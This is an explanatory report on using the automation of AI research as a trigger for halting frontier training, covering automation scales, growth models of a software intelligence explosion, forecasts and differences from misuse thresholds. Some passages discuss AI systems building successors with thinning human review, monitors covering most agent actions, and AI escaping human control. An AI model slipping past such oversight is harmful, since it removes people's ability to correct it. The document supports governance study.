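# Automated AI research as a trigger for halting frontier AI training

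## What is AI research automation, and what would a halt trigger do?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. It ranges from an engineer asking a chatbot to find a bug to software running a whole laboratory without people. The leading AI companies already automate part of their research and plan to automate more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company uses AI in its own work, gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Some scientists, politicians and company leaders think that training of the most capable models should stop or slow down once automation reaches a certain level. A halt trigger is a rule, made in advance, that specifies that level and what must happen when it is reached.

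Two worries motivate the proposal. As AI systems take over more of the research, people understand and control less of it. If the research speeds up, people have less time to notice what each new system can do and to respond. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sets out both worries, following a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. The participants disagreed widely about how likely extreme versions of these problems are, but most agreed that they are possible and that preparation should start now.

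### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data. In the later stages, post-training, it attempts tasks and is adjusted towards answers that score better. Frontier training refers to the large computing runs that produce these models. Each run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so most of the research consists of smaller experiments to find out beforehand what is worth including.

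That research begins with ideas, such as a change to the network, a new source of data, or a guess about why the last model kept failing at something. AI systems can already help to sort good ideas from bad ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), in some cases more accurately than human experts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports another test in *When AI builds itself*. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off on an unproductive detour and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion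 only about 20% of the time, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude generally has better judgement than the researchers.

The next step is to test the idea with an experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best achievable results. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

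The next step is writing code, where AI does the most. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). As Anthropic concedes, lines of code are a poor measure of progress because they don't reflect quality.

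Running an experiment can be as simple as pressing a key, or it can require spreading the work over many machines and watching for faults day and night. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that serves finished models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). To help interpret the results of experiments, AI systems draw charts, look for patterns across runs, and grade other models' answers in quantities that no human staff could read.

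The changes that survive all this go into the final training run. Here AI systems generate and filter training data and supply many of the scores used in post-training. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop that they had used internal AI tools to build around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than one person could have made. OpenAI reports that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

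AI is strong at building and weaker at choosing what to build. The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed about their own jobs for *Automation of AI R&D* expected roughly this. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

Two quantities in this process matter a great deal for any halt. One is experiment compute, the computing a company uses to test ideas rather than to do the final training run or serve customers. It limits what extra researchers, human or AI, can achieve, because they all need chips to run experiments. This is why *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* cautions that speeding up research labour fivefold would not necessarily make the research itself five times faster.

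The other is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give more capability from the same amount of computing. Some companies track it by asking how much computing they need to bring a model's training error down to a fixed level. If a new method halves that amount, the company can get as much from its existing chips as it would have got from twice as many under the old method:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

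A rule that caps only the first term on the right leaves the second free to grow.

### From assistance to full automation

People who argue about whether AI research is "automated" often have different amounts of automation in mind. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, divides the work of a frontier laboratory into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5. The last column below is an added illustration about keeping a training run healthy.

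| Level | Role of AI | Keeping a training run healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An engineer watches the run alone |
| 1 | Marginal: handy now and then, with no change in how people work | The engineer looks up an error message with a chatbot |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person drives | AI drafts a diagnostic script, and the engineer checks and runs it |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | AI investigates the fault, and the engineer decides what it means and what to try |
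| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request | The engineer asks for a stable run, then approves the repairs |
| 5 | Autonomous: needs little or no human involvement | AI finds and repairs the fault by itself |

Epoch AI admits that the ratings are quite subjective, but the scale shows a problem with any rule that refers to "most" of the research. Anthropic has applied the levels to its own work, and Pistillo and colleagues report that in August 2026 more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, Claude led 26% of it, and no part that the company measured was fully autonomous. By then, AI had taken over most of the research at Anthropic if collaboration counts, but not if AI has to lead the work or do it without people. A threshold, the measurable level at which a trigger counts as met, therefore has to specify the degree of automation as well as the share of the work.

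A halt trigger also has to specify whether AI's share of research is measured across a whole company or within each line of research. A company-wide average can hide a single line in which AI already leads every task, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such lines separately.

### Helping with research and building a successor

The top level of the scale differs in kind from those below it because AI chooses the goals. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an openly released model for mathematics and web search, makes this distinction in its own five-level scale. At the fourth level, AI plans and carries out the work within objectives that people have set. At the fifth, it also picks the objectives and coordinates improvement from one stage to the next. The project's own tasks fell between the second and fourth levels.

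The stage beyond that line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic distinguishes this from a future in which AI does most of the work but people still set directions and judge results. In that future, progress still depends on people, who can refuse to approve the next step if they dislike what they see. In a self-improving laboratory, the pace would depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI systems found better methods, and the people there might no longer follow the research well enough to know when to object.

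Two proposed tests for whether AI research is fully automated can give opposite answers. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence proposes imagining that the leading company dismissed its entire technical staff. If progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, AI research is fully automated. Pistillo and colleagues consider the handover complete once AI agents develop their successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. A company whose managers sign every decision but add almost nothing to the research would count as fully automated under the first test but not the second. This case is difficult for a halt trigger because the signatures would look like control. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people already review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the leading companies, while automated monitors handle the rest.

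The acceleration that people fear may also begin before either test is met. Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid growth in AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement) could start well before full automation, because AI would already be helping researchers substantially. A trigger set at full automation might therefore go off too late to be useful, but one that required only that AI help with research would have gone off years ago.

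The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument does not show that each generation would arrive sooner than the last, or that the gains would stay large. It also starts from a machine that outdoes people at everything, whereas the present debate concerns systems that might be excellent at AI research and still mediocre elsewhere.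 In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that current progress leads there, because the recent gains are concentrated in work that a computer can mark as right or wrong. In one experiment Salvaggio cites, agents tackled research questions from papers that had not yet been published. They managed the engineering but could not recognise a dead end and start again. This evidence concerns the agents of mid-2026, and a halt trigger is meant for the case in which later agents do better.

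### What a trigger has to contain

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that sets off a specified response when it is met. The response can be a halt, which stops a defined set of AI development activities until a further condition is met. It can also be pacing, which limits the speed of development without stopping it, for instance by capping how much larger each training run can be than the last.

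Promises to stop are often vaguer than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' plans for managing severe risks, discusses one developer's commitment to "pause development when necessary". The reviewers wanted to know exactly what would trigger the pause and through what process. Without an answer, the company would have to decide what "necessary" means when it has the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic writes that a credible pause requires specifying "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

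A halt trigger needs a measurable threshold and someone to judge whether it has been met. The judge could be the company, a government or an outside evaluator. The company knows the most about its own research but also has the most to lose if the threshold is found to have been met. The condition for lifting the halt might be a safety result, a working inspection system or a set date. If nobody settles that condition beforehand, the halt could last indefinitely or end whenever one of the parties loses patience.

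Similar responses to the same trigger can have very different effects. Suppose that two rules apply once AI leads more than half of the research tasks at any company. Both forbid training runs above a certain size, but the second also stops AI agents from working on better training methods. Under the first rule, the agents can continue with small experiments, perhaps on the chips freed by the ban. Say that within a year they find methods that need only a quarter of the computing for the same result. A company can then stay within the limit and produce a model that would earlier have taken a run four times the permitted size. Under the second rule, the methods stay roughly where they were, provided that people don't find the improvements themselves, and the cap limits AI capabilities about as much as it did at the start. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the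 ability to restrain AI, describes a regime closer to the second rule. It would ban training above a compute threshold and restrict research that weakens the threshold.

OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August 2026, though under a different condition. After early evidence that a model named Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. This was one week at one company, so it can't establish how a general halt would go.

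## Could automated research make AI progress accelerate by itself?

The case for a halt trigger depends on a feedback loop in which AI does research that yields better methods, and those methods yield better AI. AI that only makes researchers faster isn't enough. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up even if nobody hires more people or buys more chips; otherwise, automation gives a boost that fades. Economists have a fairly simple model for telling these cases apart, and most of the disagreement is about what values to use in it and what it leaves out.

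### How the loop works

Once AI can do an expert researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips will hold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates this number for OpenAI. Its coauthors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text, often short words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output equals the work of about 20 million researchers. The paper's estimates range from 2 million to 200 million, while today's frontier companies employ only thousands.

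That estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, but it might cost far more at first. If an AI system needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

The extra labour then goes into finding better methods. This already happens on a small scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025) mention in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve, an agent built by Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Better methods in turn add to the supply of labour. If a model needs less compute to run, the same chips can run more copies of it, and if training becomes more efficient, the same chips can produce a more capable model. A company can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas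 a better chip takes years to design and manufacture. Much of the debate is therefore about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress accelerates through software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed.

A loop like this doesn't guarantee acceleration. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips without causing runaway progress. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to compare this growing difficulty with the growth of the AI workforce. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them.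 If the one after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time.

If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two systems write them in a month and a half. If the difficulty keeps growing at that rate, the next doubling takes a little over a month. The intervals shrink so quickly that, in the model, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. No real process can do that, so the model must break down at some point before then. The two cases differ in whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the last.

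### The growth model and r

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research turns into progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI software, and it can be written like this:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the software improves.

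While people do the research, research effort (E) grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, E grows in proportion to software efficiency (A), because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner.

Researchers write the ratio λ/β as r, the number of times software capability doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling that effort quadruples capability. The table below uses Eth and Davidson's starting assumption that capability is doubling once a month when full automation arrives. It also sets λ at 1 and holds the stock of chips fixed.

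| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Time to a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | about 10 months |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | under 2.5 months |

Even in the r = 0.7 case, progress is fast for a while. Eth and Davidson guess, very roughly, that a 30-fold gain in a year is about what the best AI systems now get from better software, better chips and bigger budgets combined. A "fizzle" after full automation could therefore mean another year of progress at roughly the present pace, starting from systems that can already do all the research. They want anyone planning a pause around that point to account for this.

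Whether progress speeds up depends on r, and how quickly it speeds up depends on the gap between λ and β. Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three areas of AI and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. With those values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They started from a recent estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. On those figures, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

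A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which Whitfill and Wu rule out in their model. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the same arithmetic gives about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the difference shows how much λ alone can change a forecast.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected figures for several kinds of software. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate was 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain class of logic problem. Most of these figures capture gains in efficiency but miss new abilities, so Eth and Davidson adjusted them upwards to a guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered that to between 0.5 and 2, because the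 data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may explain some of the improvement. Within this final range, progress could either fizzle out or accelerate explosively.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9. The lower end of the 90% range for language models is slightly above 1. The ranges for the other two fields include values above and below 1, and one runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

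Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique inspired largely by computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. So Ho and Whitfill also tried growth in OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Those growth rates imply an r of about 0.96, which is below the threshold of 1 for self-accelerating progress. The paper count put r above 1, so the answer depends on which imperfect measure of effort is used.

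The equation may not apply to an intelligence explosion either. Jones wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that number by thousands. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries have to wait for others.

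### When AI can do most of the work but not all of it

The calculations above assume that AI does all the research. For the period before that, an older rule from computing is more useful. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work runs s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

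If a research project takes 50 weeks and AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous, the project takes ten weeks, which is five times as fast. Further improvement on that 80% can't help, because it already takes no time. If AI did the same 80% ten times as fast rather than instantly, the project would take 14 weeks, a speed-up of about 3.6. A company where AI writes 90% of the code may therefore be moving much less than ten times as fast, because writing code is only part of the work.

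The fivefold ceiling holds only if the remaining 20% of the work neither shrinks nor gets done faster. People whose tasks AI has taken over can help with that work, if it can be divided among more people. AI may also learn to do more of it. If the share that needs people falls from 20% to 10%, the ceiling rises to tenfold, and at 5% it rises to twentyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this shrinking share in a growth model, where each 1% advance in technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. The model does not account for shortages of computing power for experiments.

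Chan and colleagues cite another model, which covers both software and hardware research. In that model, automation that spreads fast enough can cause an explosion even if some tasks have not been automated. But they also note that data are lacking on which tasks will resist automation and how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### Can extra researchers make up for scarce computing?

An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week takes a week no matter how many researchers are available. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply labour by 900, while computing for experiments and training kept growing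 at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments already had to wait for chips.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, or σ, to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips can make up for it with more research labour. Below 1, they are complements, and extra labour adds little without more chips. If computing has a two-thirds weight in research and labour one-third, and labour grows 900-fold while computing stays fixed, effective research effort rises about 114-fold at σ = 2. At σ = 1 it rises just under tenfold, which is within the range that the five researchers guessed. At σ = 0.5 it rises by about half, and adding more researchers would raise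 it almost no further.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software alone can cause an intelligence explosion only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. This effect would have to be so strong that human researchers could have set off an explosion without any automation, which they find implausible. A software intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on σ being 1 or more.

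An estimate from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 put σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, at 2.58. When computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies shifted towards it so strongly that wages became a smaller share of combined spending on the two, as one would expect if computing can replace people.

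Then they ran the analysis again, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models. Those models had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, so they apparently couldn't replace them with more researchers. The new estimate was σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

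The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions, and the data are not very good. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate for OpenAI in that year, in which about 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu say that if it changed much, their second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

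The dispute depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier. Eth and Davidson think they may not. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing, and automated researchers might extrapolate better than people do. They could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. More efficient software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But this helps only if experiments of that size are still informative. Efficiency gains apply equally to the biggest training runs, so if experiments must stay near the frontier, a company can run no more of them than before.

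Some methods work only at large scale. One researcher interviewed in 2024 gave the example of training on human feedback, which helps large language models but might not have improved the small ones of a few years earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training methods have been improving by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If this gap is inherent to the technology, progress in methods will eventually stall on a fixed stock of chips. But the gap may instead exist because companies with ever more computing power have had little reason to look for methods that work well without it.

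Ho and Whitfill use a middle value of 1 for σ. They estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so r falls to a third of its value when only labour grows. This lowers their estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for progress to accelerate by itself. They propose testing this with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

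### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Two papers from 2026 ask what strength the loop would need, without requiring that AI do everything. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists with support from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. The condition for it multiplies three quantities:

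return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better methods on AI capability > 1

Each quantity is a percentage response. The return to research, for example, is the percentage by which efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort. They set it at 1 because both efficiency and research effort have been roughly tripling every year. They set the last quantity at 6.5, based on the historical relation between computing and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The middle quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

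The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. Passing the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

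The gap between the current 9% and the 15% threshold is uncertain. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pre-training. A newer estimate cited in the same paper, for all improvements in method, is tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the current figure. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the benefit from each new point is rising.

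Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that an acceleration would spread evenly. They expect it to favour work that a computer can check, where Salvaggio saw the recent gains, so progress might come in spurts. Amdahl's law applies here to the software, as well as to the researchers. If two processes each use half the computing and AI cuts one's share to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving until AI can improve the other.

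*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a number, R, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. An improvement in AI makes research more productive, and part of that benefit survives testing and integration to reach the next model. Meanwhile, further progress gets harder. R is the benefit that reaches the next model divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. When R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and when it is below 1, the effects die away.

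Burtsev simulated loops of different strengths. The simulations assume that an improvement takes six months to produce better research, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 24 years without any loop. AGI here means broad competence across important tasks, and superintelligence is a higher point on the same scale. The peak values of R below follow from Burtsev's formula.

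| Strength of the loop | Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | about 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | about 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | about 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | about 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

None of these dates is a forecast. The 24 years come from surveys of experts, and Burtsev chose the loop strengths to show different kinds of behaviour. The moderate case is the most interesting for a halt trigger because R barely passes 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, yet AGI arrives in about half the time. In every case R eventually drops, because Burtsev assumes that the current approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets harder near it. A new approach could move the limit and start the process again.

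Two of Burtsev's results complicate any threshold. First, R can pass 1 at a modest level of capability, and the change initially looks like ordinary fast progress. Second, companies can push each other's R above 1. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 alone and gain another 0.4 from the other's advances. Together they have an R of 1.1 and could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. A rule that tests each company separately could miss this.

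Training time also limits how fast the loop can run. However many researchers there are, gains can compound only once per development cycle, and frontier training runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

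### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

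In 16 of the interviews, the researcher voiced technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people had such doubts and still rated the risk among the most serious. Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas.

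Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail. Academics said that in their culture, talking about an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank. But people who believe in automated research also tend to join the companies, and the companies have a reason to impress investors, so being close to the work doesn't settle who is right. The sample also has problems, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get 25 participants and found ten of those 25 through contacts and recommendations.

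METR's *Forecasting the impacts of AI R&D acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked about the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave it a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave it 8%. Both groups answered before most of the automation of 2026. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. His estimate isn't directly comparable, since such a system could exist without making progress much faster.

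In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that such an explosion would have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

Even a large acceleration inside a laboratory might change the outside world slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the systems' capability. Some evidence supports this. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would transform the economy within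 months. It is less reassuring about losing control of AI systems, because an AI company can adopt its own models without waiting for anyone else. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems best at coding and research for internal use.

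## How does this trigger differ from triggers based on misuse?

AI companies already have thresholds for other dangers. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into important computer systems, the company is supposed to add protections before releasing it. Harm from automated AI research arises in a different way, so a response has to stop something different.

### How the harm arises

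For misuse to cause harm, a company must train a model, someone with bad intentions must get access to it, the model must give that person help they could not easily find elsewhere, and they must carry out an attack. The company can interrupt this sequence by selling only to vetted customers, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and running monitors that block the requests the model fails to refuse. Even after an attack, vaccines or software repairs can limit the damage.

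Governments can also act to prevent misuse. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling access for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The department lifted the ban less than three weeks later, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Restricting users made sense because the concern was about who could use the models.

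Research automation doesn't require an attacker, because a company's own staff can use one model to develop the next, and the model does what they ask. Refusals and access limits don't help, since the company wants the model to comply and everyone involved has permission to use it. The June order did restrict some use inside the company, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). But the restriction was based on nationality, so an American researcher could still lawfully use the models to build the next ones.

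Anthropic's handling of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, shows how a company can address misuse without limiting research automation. Anthropic's staff had a version of the model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its public announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, Anthropic then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Although the public could not use the model, Anthropic's staff used it widely and reported a large gain in productivity, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

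Companies also give AI systems more freedom in-house than they give customers' chatbots. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal systems that can change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

The two dangers overlap. An employee could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and a thief who stole an automated researcher could use it to build something more dangerous. Vetting and security help in both cases, but they don't protect against a developer that uses its own model as it intended.

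### What this means for a halt

Rules that apply at release can miss this internal use entirely. Kwon and Casper found that a bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could be enforced only against systems that a company releases. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the European Union's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. California and New York have laws that do cover internal use, but they mainly require companies to write a plan for managing the risks, follow it and report on it. Delaney and colleagues point out that these state laws set no minimum standard for the plan.

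The gap between the models AI companies use internally and those they release could also widen. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may hesitate to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. If they do withhold them, a rule that applies only at release would never cover the models that matter most for acceleration. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside them.

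Research automation also affects when other dangers arrive. A biological-weapons threshold concerns one ability, but if AI speeds up AI research, it can bring forward hacking, weapons design and the ability to escape human control all at once, while some defences stay as slow as before. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Suppose a dangerous biological ability is three years away and a vaccine plant takes two years to build. If AI progress becomes four times as fast, the ability arrives in nine months, but the plant still takes two years.

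This doesn't apply equally to every danger. In hacking, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so they might speed up together. Progress in biology may depend on slow laboratory experiments, in which case the dangerous ability would not arrive four times sooner. AI might also become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is at everything else. Nobody knows the order in which these abilities will arrive, which matters as much as how quickly they do.

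Faster progress also leaves less time between a warning and the danger. Suppose a company sets an alarm at a level of ability one year of ordinary progress below the dangerous level, and tests its models every three months. At today's pace, it gets about four tests between the alarm and the danger. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the year shrinks to about five weeks, and a model could pass both levels between two tests. Legal reporting has the same problem, because California and New York ask for summaries of internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and three months would then contain two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A trigger for research automation therefore has to go off early enough to preserve the warning time that the other triggers rely on.

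The last difference is that with automated research, further development is how the harm happens. This is the main argument for halting development as well as release. Each model helps to build the next, so the process continues if a company cancels every product launch but carries on with its research. By contrast, a model that could help terrorists does little harm while it stays on a secure server and nobody uses it for anything dangerous. Its developer can keep studying it, and even train a better one, without increasing the number of people who could misuse it.

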